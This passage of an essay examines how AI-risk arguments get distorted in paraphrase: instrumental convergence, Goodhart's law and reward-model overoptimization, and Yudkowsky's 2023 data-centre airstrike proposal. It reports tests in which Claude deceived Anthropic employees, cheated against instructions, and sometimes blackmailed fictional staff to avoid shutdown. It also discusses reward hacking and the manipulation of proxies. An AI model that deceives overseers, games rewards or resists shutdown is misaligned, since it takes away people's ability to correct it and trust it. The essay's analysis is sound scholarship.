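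The critics are right that Bostrom's thesis covers a wide range of goals and does not require an agent to have just one. But Yudkowsky's reply does not settle the rest of Amodei's objection. The AI in Yudkowsky's example still combines its many goals into a single score and chooses whatever scores highest, and Amodei doubts that AI models work like that at all. Zvi responds that he expects a sufficiently advanced AI to outgrow its psychological complexity and act more or less optimally. He also argues that even an agent guided by virtues or rules would see the point of becoming more powerful. A summary that reports only the "strawman" charge will miss this, which is the actual disagreement.

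The charge about inevitability is harder to judge because Amodei names nobody. Yudkowsky doesn't claim inevitability in his reply, but the LessWrong wiki comes close by saying that all advanced AIs will pursue these goals. Zvi himself calls it "completely inevitable as a default" that some AI systems will become misaligned in dangerous ways. "As a default" is a qualifier, much like Omohundro's "unless", and a hurried reader could easily drop it.

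Amodei rejects the idea that misalignment is "inevitable, or even probable, from first principles", but he calls it a real risk. One of his examples is a model that picks up a power-hungry personality from fiction. A writer who tries to remove the suggestion of malice by saying that nobody worries about power-hungry AI would therefore misrepresent him. His reason for worrying is different from Omohundro's.

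Hamlin (2026) made a more basic mistake in a summary of Amodei's essay. Its "key takeaways" include the claim that power-seeking "emerges naturally in AI training" because resources help with almost any goal. Amodei wrote something like this, but he was describing a view he went on to criticize, so a reader of the summary would mistake him for one of the pessimists.

### Reporting what an AI system did

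Amodei's essay also describes AI models misbehaving in tests, often in terms of what the model thought. In one experiment, Anthropic gave its model Claude training data suggesting that the company was evil, and Claude deceived Anthropic's employees "under the belief that it should be trying to undermine evil people". In another, Claude had instructions not to cheat in training environments where cheating was possible. It cheated anyway, "decided it must be a 'bad person'" and then behaved destructively in other ways.

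The belief and the decision are explanations for the observed deception, cheating and destructive behaviour. There is some support for the decision. Amodei reports that the wider bad behaviour stopped when Anthropic changed the instructions to invite cheating, as one would expect if the model's view of itself mattered. Other explanations might also fit this result. For example, the new wording could have stopped the model from linking cheating with disobedience, even if the model had no view of itself as good or bad.

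In the case that looks most like instrumental convergence, Claude learned that it faced shutdown and sometimes blackmailed the fictional employees who controlled the shutdown button. Self-preservation for the sake of another goal is only one possible reason, though many people will summarize the case as an AI trying to survive. Amodei suggests elsewhere in the essay that stories about rebellious machines could shape how models behave, and a model imitating such a story might also resort to blackmail. A careful summarizer reports the blackmail, says that it happened sometimes and in a test, and attributes any motive to whoever proposed it.

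### Paraphrases compared

A faithful short version of the thesis is: "Many different goals would give a capable AI system a reason to gain resources and avoid shutdown, so it is likely to do both unless something counteracts the tendency." For the theorem, it is: "In simplified worlds with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open." The grades below cover only how well each paraphrase restates its argument, not the rest of the work it comes from.

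| Paraphrase | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| For a wide range of ends, similar means are rational (Gallow) | Faithful | Keeps the range of goals and claims nothing about catastrophe |
| A default tendency of virtually any AI system unless designers counteract it (EA Forum, on drives) | Faithful, with a slip | Keeps "unless" but loses "sufficiently advanced" |
| All intelligent agents would converge on these goals (EA Forum, on the thesis) | Strengthened | "A wide range" becomes "all" |
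| All advanced AIs will pursue these goals (LessWrong Wiki) | Strengthened | A reason to act becomes a certainty |
| A robot will kill anyone who threatens its coffee run (Russell, quoted in the *Debate on Instrumental Convergence*) | Strengthened | Drops the conditions of the toy example |
| Goals will always justify the means, in AI of the kind we already have (Responsible Intelligent Systems) | Strengthened | Adds "always" and extends the claim to existing systems |
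| Intelligence brings a drive to dominate (Scientific American) | Wrong | Replaces a means to a goal with an instinct |
| Intelligence brings a will to power (Popular Science) | Wrong | Makes power an end in itself |
| AI models must have a single narrow goal (Amodei) | Wrong | The thesis covers many goals, held singly or together |
| Amodei thinks power-seeking emerges naturally in training (Hamlin) | Wrong | Credits him with the view he criticizes |

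## Restating Goodhart's law with its conditions

The social media clicks in Russell's reply to LeCun are a proxy, something easy to measure that stands in for what people want, such as an article worth reading. Goodhart's law is the observation that a proxy tends to lose its value when people use it as a target. Alignment researchers often cite the law because nobody can write down "a good answer" as a formula, so developers train AI systems on proxies instead.

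Most people know Goodhart's law as the slogan "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." A reader could take this to mean that the measure will overstate the results, that further effort will stop helping, that people would have done better not to try, or that disaster will follow. The evidence for the milder readings is much better than the evidence for disaster.

### How the wording changed

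Charles Goodhart, an economist who served as Chief Adviser to the Bank of England, stated the original law in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy. He wrote that any statistical regularity people have observed "will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it in order to control something. For example, a central bank might notice that spending rises and falls with a certain measure of the money supply, and try to control spending by limiting that measure. This can fail because financial institutions can easily devise new types of assets, according to a reference book quoted on McIntyre's (2000) web page about the law's history. If the new assets don't count towards the limit, spending can rise while the measure stays the same.

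In *The 'awful idea of accountability'* (1996), Hoskin gave the law as "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure". This version replaces a statistical regularity with any measure, and pressure for control with a target, so it applies to school exams as easily as to the money supply. It also drops "tend to" and adds "every", which turns a tendency into a rule without exceptions.

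The slogan comes from an article by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern (1997), adapted from a lecture at Girton College, Cambridge, about the auditing of universities. She removed "every" from Hoskin's version, and her ending is milder, because a measure can stop being good without becoming bad. When the slogan is quoted alone, readers miss her next sentence, which also treats the effect as a matter of degree. The more people expect students to get a 2.1 (an upper second-class degree), the less a 2.1 reveals about any one student.

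Strathern noted that Hoskin called this Goodhart's law, and many people now credit her sentence to Goodhart himself. That sentence is the second rewording of what he wrote, and it omits his "tend to" and his reference to statistics.

None of the three wordings includes the claim that the thing people care about gets worse. In Goodhart's version, a statistical relationship collapses. In Strathern's example, degree classes no longer distinguish between students, though the students may have learned as much as ever.

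Some later definitions drop the target too. FORRT's *Goodhart's Law*, a glossary entry for researchers, describes the observation that "measuring something inherently changes user behaviour". McIntyre similarly compares the law to Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, because measuring a system usually disturbs it. But a central bank that watches the money supply without targeting it gives banks no reason to invent new assets. Others conclude that all targets are bad. The blog post *goodhart as epistemologist* replies that Goodhart could hardly have believed this, given his job.

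### Four ways a proxy can fail

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, remark that people have stretched the term so far that its meaning may now be ambiguous. They separate four mechanisms:

| Variant | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Choosing high scores also means choosing lucky errors | A team that drafts basketball players by height alone gets tall players, but not the best ones |
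| Extremal | The relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds at extreme scores | Longer answers are better in the training data, so a system learns to write far too much |
| Causal | Changing the proxy doesn't change the goal | A teacher raises pupils' grades in the records, and the pupils learn nothing more |
| Adversarial | Someone with other goals exploits the proxy | Officials pay for dead cobras, so people breed cobras |

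The basketball example is from *Embedded Agency* (2019), and the one about long answers is from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). The other two are from Manheim and Garrabrant, who call the cobra story, set in British India, only supposedly historical.

Goodhart's own case is closest to the adversarial variant, since banks have their own reasons to get around a limit. The forum post *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that the regressional variant doesn't seem to be what the original law was about. The objection is reasonable, because drafting players by height doesn't make the relationship between height and ability collapse. Height was already an imperfect guide to ability, and selecting on it leaves the same error in place.

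The variants also differ in how bad they are and how easily people can avoid them. Manheim and Garrabrant write that the regressional effect "cannot be avoided", because every inexact proxy contains some error, but in their model, selecting on the proxy still improves the goal on average. The cobra scheme supposedly left more cobras than before, but officials could have prevented that by not offering the reward. A writer who attributes both the unavoidability of the regressional effect and the harm of the cobra scheme to Goodhart's law in general makes it sound as if selecting on a proxy inevitably does harm. Manheim and Garrabrant don't claim this, and they point out that teaching pupils general test-taking skills can weaken the correlation between two tests without making the overall outcome worse.

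### Testing the slogan with numbers

Suppose a company chooses among many answers to a question. Each answer has a true value *V*, but the company sees only a proxy score, which is *V* plus an error. *V* and the error are independent, and each follows a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1), so an answer picked at random has an expected true value of 0.

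An answer with a proxy score of 4 has an expected true value of 2, because the true value and the error have the same distribution and so each accounts for half of the score on average. If their variances differ, the expected true value is the score multiplied by Var(*V*) / (Var(*V*) + Var(error)).

The measure overstates the answer's value by a factor of two, but it still helps. A true value of 2 is better than about 98% of all answers, and an answer that scores 4 has only about a 0.2% chance of being worse than average. The expected value remains half the score however high the score goes, so a score of 8 would imply an expected value of 4.

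The slogan is still true in Strathern's sense. Across all answers, the correlation between score and true value is 0.71. Among the roughly one in 60 answers that score above 3, the correlation is only about 0.31, so the score is a poor guide to which of them is best. But the average true value of these answers is about 1.75, far above the overall average of 0.

*Embedded Agency* describes the regressional variant as the easiest to beat, while Manheim and Garrabrant call it unavoidable. Both descriptions fit this example, because the company can correct the overstatement by halving every score but still can't tell which answers had lucky errors.

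The result changes if the error is heavy-tailed, which roughly means that extreme errors are much more common than under a bell curve. The last column below shows the result when the error follows a standard heavy-tailed distribution, Student's *t* with three degrees of freedom, instead of a normal distribution.

| Proxy score | Expected true value, normal error | Expected true value, heavy-tailed error |
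|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.4 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.2 |

When errors are heavy-tailed, an answer that scores 20 is almost certainly an ordinary answer with a huge error, because huge errors are far more common than huge true values. Above a score of about 4, choosing a higher-scoring answer lowers the expected true value.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a general version of this, assuming that the error is independent of the true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail. As the company raises the minimum score it will accept, the expected true value of the accepted answers then approaches the average for all answers, so strong selection gains nothing. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) calls the effect weak when the error is normally distributed. It calls the effect strong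 when the error follows a power law with a heavier tail than the goal's, because score and goal are then negatively correlated among the top scores.

"Catastrophic" in the title of the paper by Kwa and colleagues therefore means only that optimizing a proxy ends up no better than not optimizing at all. In the table, the expected value under heavy-tailed error never falls below 0, which is what the company would get by choosing at random. A reader who sees the title without the definition will imagine something much worse.

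Even without heavy-tailed error, the expected true value can stop rising as scores increase if the error depends on the true value, as real errors probably do. In a footnote, Kwa and colleagues describe an error that is normally distributed when the true value lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. Nearly all the answers with very high scores are then mediocre ones with large errors, so the expected true value levels off. The footnote gives the limit as 0, but it should be 1, because the better of these mediocre answers need smaller errors to reach the same score. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) offers a formal treatment that doesn't assume the error is independent of the true value.

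### What happens in language models

Developers often train a language model with a reward model, a second model trained to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. The reward model's score is a proxy for human preferences. In 2022 Gao and colleagues measured the effect of optimizing that score too hard. Human judgements are expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people and trained smaller proxy models on its choices. They then optimized a language model for the proxy score and scored its answers with the gold model.

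They tried two methods. In best-of-*n* sampling, the language model writes *n* answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself so that it gives high-scoring answers more often. In both cases they measured how far the answers had moved from those of the starting model, using the KL divergence. This is 0 when two models give every answer the same probability, and it grows as they differ. If *d* is the square root of the KL divergence, the true reward (here, the gold score) followed these formulas:

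- best-of-*n* sampling: *R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β*d*)
- reinforcement learning: *R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β log *d*)

The starting model's reward counts as 0. The constants α and β depend on the proxy model, among other things. Roughly, α sets how fast the reward rises at first, and β sets how strongly over-optimization lowers it.

The first formula expands to α*d* − β*d*². Its slope, α − 2β*d*, is zero at *d* = α/(2β), where the reward peaks at α²/(4β). The reward falls back to the starting model's level at *d* = α/β, twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, the same calculation gives a peak at *d* = e^(α/β − 1), and the reward returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times that distance.

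In a summary of this result, "too much optimization lowers the reward from its peak" is a much weaker claim than "optimization makes the model worse than it was at the start", because losing the entire gain takes far more optimization than reaching the peak. In an invented example where α is 1 and β is 0.2, the reward peaks at *d* = 2.5, a KL divergence of 6.25. For best-of-*n* sampling, the KL divergence is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, so the peak comes at about 1,400 answers per question. If the formula held that far out, losing the entire gain would take about 200 billion answers per question, while the largest experiment used 60,000.

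Larger proxy models and more training data both reduced over-optimization. Gao and colleagues also calculated that developers could delay it by periodically collecting fresh feedback and retraining the proxy. Under simplifying assumptions, splitting reinforcement learning into *k* rounds adds β*d* log *k* to the final reward.

They warned against extrapolating their results, because their models weren't capable enough to manipulate the proxy on purpose. The experiment also treats the gold model's choices as correct, so it can't detect the problem that worried the invented researcher, in which human raters approve answers that only look right.

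The exact formulas are less certain than the rise and fall they describe. Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, studied methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model. They found the reinforcement learning formula fitted well, but a plain quadratic in *d* fitted about as well.

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) derive a limit on how much developers can improve true reward with a given amount of preference data. In their model, the gain can't exceed σ√(2 min{*K*, log(1 + 2*pM*)}), where *K* is the KL divergence from the starting model, *M* is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy, σ is the spread of true reward among answers, and *p* is the share of answers relevant to a given question. Once *K* passes roughly log(*pM*), moving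 further from the starting model doesn't raise this limit and risks over-optimization.

More data raises the limit only slowly. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log *M*, which raises the attainable gain by about 41% if *K* grows to match and *p* is ignored. Experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons and a much larger gold model than the one from 2022 closely fitted the predicted square-root pattern. The formula gives an upper limit on developers' gains but doesn't predict the size of possible losses.

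A common safeguard is to penalize the model for moving far from its starting point. Kwa and colleagues proved that this can fail if the proxy's error is heavy-tailed. A model can then get an arbitrarily high proxy score with almost no KL divergence from its starting point, by very rarely giving an answer with a huge error. But if the error is light-tailed and independent of the true value, relaxing the penalty lets the true value grow without limit.

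The two open reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested appeared to be light-tailed, but Gao and colleagues had still seen the true reward fall. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the error depends on the true value, so a summary shouldn't report that they found current reward models safe to optimize.

### From "beyond some point" to catastrophe

Some alignment writing keeps the conditions when it restates Goodhart's law. *Embedded Agency* attributes the extremal problem to "optimizing too hard" and says that "typical" outputs avoid it. Gao and colleagues cite a theoretical result by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell that a proxy that ignores some features leads to an unbounded loss "under certain conditions".

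Other sentences are looser, sometimes in the same paper. Aouad and colleagues write in their abstract that performance "can plateau or degrade", but when describing their setup, they write that because the reward model is an imperfect proxy, pushing its score up "eventually drives expected gold reward downward". The second version drops "can" and treats imperfection as enough to cause the decline. But the proxy with normally distributed error is also imperfect, and a higher score on it always implies a higher expected value. Someone restating the second version could easily write that "optimizing any proxy ends in catastrophe".

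The strong version has a serious case behind it that doesn't depend on random noise. A proxy for what people want will probably leave something out. If the measured and unmeasured things compete for the same resources, a system that keeps improving the measured ones will keep taking resources from the unmeasured ones. A more powerful optimizer also gets further into situations where nobody has checked the proxy, which is why Manheim and Garrabrant consider Goodhart effects especially critical for AI. And a capable enough system could deliberately manipulate the proxy, which Gao and colleagues call entirely plausible.

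Theoretical work gives the strong version some support. El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that it may apply to essentially any algorithm that changes its complex environment. Aouad and colleagues cite a 2026 model by Marklund and colleagues in which an agent that optimizes over a large space of outcomes performs catastrophically with high probability. Under the 2022 formulas, the true reward can also fall without limit as *d* grows, although Gao and colleagues' warning about extrapolation applies most strongly at large *d*.

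Even so, getting from an imperfect proxy to a catastrophe requires several conditions:

- The proxy's errors are of a harmful kind. They may be heavy-tailed, depend on the true value, reflect something the proxy leaves out, or be open to manipulation.
- The system optimizes hard enough to reach the point where the proxy fails, and nobody stops it or corrects the proxy first.
- Raising the proxy further actively damages the true goal. Otherwise the effort may simply be wasted, as in *Catastrophic Goodhart*.
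- The system controls enough for the damage to be catastrophic. A chatbot that learns to write overlong answers has over-optimized a proxy too, but it mostly wastes its readers' time.

Someone who expects very powerful AI may think all four conditions are likely to hold for such a system. A critic who disputes this has to address those conditions. Pointing out that exams and sales targets often work well refutes only the slogan, which leaves the conditions out.

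A faithful short version of the law is "A proxy tends to become less reliable when people optimize for it, and beyond some point more optimization may stop helping or do harm." A faithful short version of the strong form is "If a very capable AI system optimizes hard for a proxy that omits things people value, and nobody corrects it in time, the result could be catastrophic." A writer who has room only for the slogan should credit it to Strathern.

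## Reporting the policy proposal in the 2023 Time article

A summary of a policy proposal has to say who should act, against whom and in what circumstances. Many retellings of Eliezer Yudkowsky's article *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, which TIME published on 29 March 2023, left out these details. Some readers came away believing that he wanted to use nuclear weapons against countries that build AI. He hadn't written that, but what he did write was extreme enough that some critics thought the difference hardly mattered.

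### What Yudkowsky proposed

Yudkowsky was responding to an open letter that asked AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. He refused to sign because he thought it asked for too little. He thought "the most likely result of building a superhumanly smart AI" is that everyone on Earth dies. He limited this prediction to "anything remotely like the current circumstances" and said people could in principle survive building one, with enough preparation and new scientific insights. He thought the work could easily take 30 years or more and that nobody would get a second try.

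Eliezer Yudkowsky called for an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, the long computations that produce the most capable AI systems. Governments and militaries would get no exceptions. Countries would shut down all large clusters of GPUs, the chips used for training, and track every GPU sold. They would also cap the computing power anyone could use to train an AI system, and lower the cap as training methods became more efficient.

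Most of the dispute concerns two sentences about enforcement. In the first, Yudkowsky wanted governments to fear a shooting war less than a breach of the moratorium, and to "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" if intelligence indicated that a country "outside the agreement" was building a GPU cluster. In the second, he wanted diplomats to make explicit that preventing extinction by AI is "a priority above preventing a full nuclear exchange", and allied nuclear countries to be willing to "run some risk of nuclear exchange" if necessary to reduce the risk of large training runs.

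Yudkowsky didn't say how reliable the intelligence about a data center would have to be, how large a risk of nuclear war was acceptable, or what governments should try before an airstrike.

### Paraphrases, from the closest to the most distant

Some accounts left out enforcement. Business Insider opened its report with Yudkowsky's call to "shut it all down". At a White House briefing on 30 March, a reporter told the press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, that according to an expert "literally everyone on Earth will die" without an indefinite pause on AI development. The American Presidency Project transcript records laughter, and Jean-Pierre answered that the administration had a comprehensive process in place.

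Fox News' *White House responds to concerns about AI development* names the reporter as Peter Doocy and prints the fuller quotation, with "most likely" and "current circumstances". Doocy's question dropped both qualifiers and changed the condition under which Yudkowsky predicted everyone would die, from somebody building superhuman AI to governments failing to agree on a pause. If AI research stalled without such an agreement, only Doocy's version would turn out false. In Doocy's defence, Yudkowsky himself dropped "most likely" near the end of the article, where he wrote "If we go ahead on this everyone will die".

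The most accurate accounts of enforcement describe it as something states would do under certain conditions. A later profile in TIME said that Yudkowsky had proposed multinational agreements that would allow governments to bomb a rogue data centre "in the case of violations". This correctly presents bombing as a conditional act by governments, but it suggests that only countries that had joined the agreement could be targeted, whereas Yudkowsky was writing about countries that had not. The profile also leaves out the nuclear risk, which makes the proposal sound more like ordinary arms control than it was.

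Some of Yudkowsky's defenders softened the proposal in the same way. In forum discussions they called the airstrike a way of enforcing a treaty, or said that governments would use it only after diplomacy and sanctions had failed. Perhaps they would, but he had set out no such sequence in the article. (He later called the whole policy a last resort.)

Data Center Dynamics' headline, *Be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike*, comes almost word for word from the Time article. The story's first sentence reports Yudkowsky's belief that "we should be prepared to blow up rogue data centers". This keeps "rogue" and the idea of being prepared but replaces governments with "we".

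The paraphrase "bomb data centers" is further from the article's text. Futurism quoted the airstrike sentence with its condition about a country outside the agreement, but omitted the sentence about nuclear exchange and added that Yudkowsky wanted to shut AI down "by any means necessary", which was not his phrase. The Lifeboat Foundation reposted Futurism's text under the headline *Machine Learning Expert Calls for Bombing Data Centers*, which leaves out the agreement, the country outside it and the government that would do the bombing. Someone who read only the headline could think Yudkowsky wanted to bomb the data centres that companies were already running, when he wanted countries to shut those down.

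In a later article, Futurism mentioned in passing that Yudkowsky had "previously called for bombing machine learning data centers". By then the conditions were missing from the body as well as the headline.

VICE's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* is harder to grade. Yudkowsky ranked preventing extinction above preventing a full nuclear exchange, which implies that he considers extinction worse. But the headline replaces extinction with developing advanced AI. Yudkowsky might accept that substitution, because he expects developing advanced AI under present conditions to lead to extinction. Most readers don't share that expectation and will think he prefers nuclear war to a new technology. VICE combined his ranking with his prediction and presented the result as something he had said.

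Below the headline, VICE went further and reported that the world must "threaten to nuke countries that won't stop researching the new technology". This amounts to the "calls for nuclear strikes" paraphrase. It replaces an airstrike with a nuclear weapon, and building a GPU cluster with research in general. It also changes who would use nuclear weapons first.

VICE also assumed that the United States and China were the countries most likely to bomb each other's data centres in Yudkowsky's scenario. In the Time article, Yudkowsky wanted China to see that the United States was not seeking an advantage, and he said governments should not frame anything as a conflict between national interests. VICE quoted both his sentences on enforcement, so a patient reader could have noticed the first of these changes.

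"Calls for violence" is the paraphrase furthest from the article, because it omits the international agreement, the data centres that would be targeted and the governments that would act. In *AI doomers will doom us*, Haldar first writes that doomers "want to start blowing up stuff", which turns a proposal for governments into a plan by activists. His next paragraph, which mentions airstrikes on data centres even at the risk of a nuclear exchange, is much closer to the article.

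### Yudkowsky's clarification

Yudkowsky responded on Twitter, and a forum copy of the article includes his notes, dated 30 and 31 March. He denied having suggested nuclear strikes on countries that refuse to sign. He said he meant that other countries should be willing to destroy a data centre that might kill everyone, even if the non-signatory building it had nuclear weapons and threatened to retaliate with them. The "risk of nuclear exchange" was the risk that the non-signatory would carry out this threat. He added that he still supported the taboo against using nuclear weapons first.

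He also explained why he had been so explicit. If Britain, the United States and China came to believe that large training runs might wipe out humanity, they would not let Russia go ahead with one, and Russia would need to know this in advance. Otherwise it might build the data centre, believing that a nuclear threat would make the others back down. Yudkowsky argued that the three countries should be just as clear even if they were mistaken about AI, because Russia would need to know what they would do to avoid a miscalculation.

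Yudkowsky conceded that most international agreements bind only the countries that sign them, and that it would be extraordinary for an alliance to declare its intent to strike a non-signatory. As a precedent, he cited Israel's 1981 airstrike on Osirak, an unfinished nuclear reactor in Iraq. He did not expect governments to adopt the proposal, but he thought a plan that needed every country to sign voluntarily would be impossible.

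### Whether military force counts as violence

In his note of 30 March, Yudkowsky argued that all law rests on force, since people who defy it go to jail and may be shot if they try to escape. He said he had been frank about this so that opponents could argue that his treaty was not worth the force it would require. But he objected to the word "violence", because people who say they oppose violence don't usually mean that nobody may fight off a mugger, and because he thought the word commonly distinguishes unlawful force from lawful force. For example, he said he disagreed with some restrictive local planning rules but did not endorse shooting a councillor who enforced them.

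Yudkowsky wrote that someone could make a case for John Brown, the American abolitionist who took up arms against slavery. A defender who reports that Yudkowsky rejects illegal violence in every circumstance therefore also overstates his position.

Some forum readers rejected his distinction because a bombing is violent whoever orders it. In that sense "calls for violence" is accurate, but it also describes anyone who wants the police to carry guns, so readers learn little from it about this proposal. Many people will also picture a lone attacker. "Calls for military force" is nearly as short and makes clear that he was addressing governments.

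Yudkowsky returned to the subject on 13 April 2026 in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*. He distinguishes "two different shapes of violence" there, so he now seems willing to use the word for lawful force as well. Askwho Casts AI, which published an audio version, summarizes the essay as a case for a global treaty on the specialized hardware behind frontier AI. According to the summary, he argues that violent or extralegal resistance would not work, because shutting down one company, researcher or national data centre would not change the overall trajectory. In 2023 he had also called unlawful force harmful to society, but someone who knew only the summary might think he objects to such attacks solely because they would fail.

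If somebody attacks an AI company or its staff, a commentator may blame writers who warn about extinction. Anyone reporting this should work out whether a writer is accused of calling for violence or of writing warnings that led someone to commit it. The accuser has to quote the passage to show the first, and needs evidence of what the attacker read and why he acted to show the second. Pointing to the text doesn't fully answer the second accusation, because an author who has only ever argued for treaties could still have a reader who decides that the danger justifies anything.

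The same standard applies to Yudkowsky. He wrote in 2023 that people who misdescribed his call for law and treaty as a call for violence might "even encourage actual terrorism", but he offered no evidence that misdescribing it could have that effect.

### The case against the proposal and its wording

Critics can object to Yudkowsky's proposal without misquoting it. He accepted a risk of nuclear war without saying how large it could be, and his clarification made the position more extreme in one respect, because in his example the allies would still want to stop Russia "even if it were a true and certain fact" that Russia would respond with nuclear weapons. One forum commenter agreed that he had not called for a nuclear first strike but thought it strange to dwell on this, because provoking a second strike is still terrible.

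Readers' reactions are also good evidence that the wording was unclear. Yudkowsky hoped that his meaning would be obvious to anyone who hadn't been lied to about the article. But on a forum where many people knew his work, one commenter accused him of calling for nuclear strikes, then reread the article and withdrew the claim. Another critic correctly took him to mean a threat to bomb data centres in nuclear-armed countries, but found the passage vague and asked to be corrected if this reading was wrong. Careful readers could therefore work out what he meant, but some who knew his work still misread or misremembered him.

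*Policy discussions follow strong contextualizing norms* (Richard Ngo, 2023) describes how people in policy debates often hear a value judgement as an endorsement of an action. Ngo advises writers who are used to having their claims judged in isolation to allow for this. Yudkowsky's statement that one catastrophe matters more than another is a value judgement, and many people will predictably hear it as support for the lesser catastrophe.

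Commenters on *Policy discussions follow strong contextualizing norms* disagreed about whether Yudkowsky could have prevented the misreading. One argued that many people can't keep all the parts of the nuclear sentence in mind, so they "substitute a simpler sentence" that he never wrote, and that the alternative was to include a small lecture on international relations. Another replied that there were easier fixes, such as replacing the vague "run some risk", and that he could have found the sentences people were likely to misread by thinking for five minutes. The clarification supports the second commenter, because Yudkowsky needed only a couple of sentences to rule out a nuclear first strike, and they would have fitted in the original article.

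A critic can also accept Yudkowsky's account of what he meant and judge the policy by its likely results. VICE argued that an American airstrike on China, or a Chinese one on the United States, would certainly start a war, and pointed out that the Pentagon had shot down a Chinese balloon. A forum critic doubted that the threat would work, because a nuclear-armed country would suspect a bluff and fear that giving in would invite further demands. It might hide its data centres and speed up its AI research, in which case the threat would raise the danger of nuclear war without reducing the danger from AI. The same critic thought that a world worried enough to make such threats would have better options, such as cutting off a country's supply of chips or spending vastly more on alignment research.

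Precedent also gives Yudkowsky's proposal little support. A commenter on a forum post about the article, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, called the proposal "an unprecedented sanctioning of force". Countries had sometimes used force to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, but they had never signed a treaty to bomb anyone suspected of having a reactor. The Osirak strike is also a poor guide to the hardest case, because Iraq had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

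How reasonable the proposal seems depends heavily on Yudkowsky's prediction. Suppose, as a rough invented example, that a nuclear war would kill half of humanity. If we count only people alive today and ignore cases where both disasters happen, enforcing the halt saves lives on average when it adds less than two percentage points to the chance of nuclear war for each point it takes off the chance of extinction. If the halt lowers the chance of extinction by 60 points, enforcing it saves lives on average even if that makes nuclear war certain. If the halt lowers it by only one point, enforcement loses lives on average once it adds more than two points to the chance of nuclear war.

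TIME's profile reported that Yudkowsky puts the chance of AI wiping out humanity at 99%. Someone who puts it at 2% can understand his proposal and still find it appalling. A summary that reports the proposed airstrikes but omits his prediction leaves out a premise the proposal depends on, and makes Yudkowsky seem to want a war over computer chips.

### A summary for both sides

Writers on either side can separate what Yudkowsky said from what follows from it and from what people heard.

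| Statement about the proposal | Status |
|---|---|
| Governments should be willing to bomb a rogue data centre in a country outside the agreement | Said |
| Nuclear-armed allies should accept some risk of nuclear war | Said |
| They should be willing to strike even if a nuclear-armed country threatens to retaliate | Follows, and he later confirmed it |
| Human extinction would be worse than nuclear war | Follows from his ranking |
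| The policy could lead to a war that kills billions | Follows if the target country would retaliate on that scale |
| Governments should use nuclear weapons first | Heard by some, and he denied it |
| Private citizens should attack data centres | Heard by some, but he addressed governments |

A reporter can use most of these statements if readers can tell which kind they are. A reporter can write "He accepts some risk of nuclear war" without defending it. "His plan could kill billions" is a critic's conclusion, so the reporter should attribute it to the critic by name. How people understood the proposal can also be newsworthy, as long as the reporter presents it as their interpretation.

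In a two-sentence summary, a supporter would insist on the prediction and the role of governments, and an opponent would insist on the country that never agreed and the nuclear risk. The clarification should come last and as a later statement, because the article's first readers did not have it:

In a March 2023 TIME article, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that building superhumanly smart AI under anything like current conditions would most likely kill everyone, and he called for an indefinite worldwide halt to large AI training runs. He wanted governments to be willing to bomb a rogue data centre in a country that had not agreed to the halt, even at some risk of nuclear war. He later said that he meant the risk of retaliation, not a nuclear first strike.

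## Reducing an argument to a slogan or an image

Most people will not repeat a two-sentence summary in full. They are more likely to remember a phrase like "bomb data centers", so anyone who wants an argument to spread has to expect most of its audience to know it only as a short phrase. A writer can choose that phrase or avoid venues that have no room for more than one.

### Five words or full detail

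In *You Get About Five Words*, Raymond Arnold (2019) argues that the more people you want to coordinate, the less you can tell them. Two colleagues who talk for three hours every workday exchange about 4.3 million words a year. Ten people might read a few books for you. You can count on a hundred people to read several blog posts, a thousand to read one, and thousands to read "about five words".

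The best argument for slogans is that people will shorten an idea anyway, so an author who writes the short version can at least choose which part survives. In a 2026 follow-up, *You get about.… how many words exactly?*, Arnold guesses that the limit comes from working memory, which holds roughly four to seven "chunks". A listener who isn't very interested keeps what fits into one moment of attention, then has to make room for a point of his own. In Arnold's example, "ML-based superintelligence would kill everyone" becomes "AI will kill us" or just "AI doom".

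Arnold warned at the top of the 2019 post that he had made up his numbers or sourced them sketchily. Daniel Filan, whose review Arnold reprints in the follow-up, objected that the title contains the number but not the warning, so readers remember the number. Filan also doubted that a chunk is only one word, and Arnold agreed that if chunks are longer, people could take in more than five words. Another reader pointed out that millions of people have read *Harry Potter*. Arnold replies to such objections that the limit applies to people who aren't yet motivated to listen, and that a writer can use the five words to get them to read more.

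The opposing view comes from the Centre for Effective Altruism, which promotes a movement to work out how to do the most good. *The fidelity model of spreading ideas* (Vaughan, 2017) judges a channel by how many ideas it can cover, how much detail it allows, whether its setting helps people change their minds, and whether speakers can improve the message over time. A heated political argument on Twitter fails all four tests, while a long conversation does well.

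Vaughan's main example is earning to give, the idea of taking a well-paid job to donate more. Its supporters had set out the conditions in a 15-page philosophy paper and a 100-page thesis, but one headline read "Join Wall Street. Save the world." According to Vaughan, publicity like this can backfire because people who would have liked the full idea may reject the crude version and never reconsider. The Centre therefore shifted from mass media to books, podcasts and in-person meetings.

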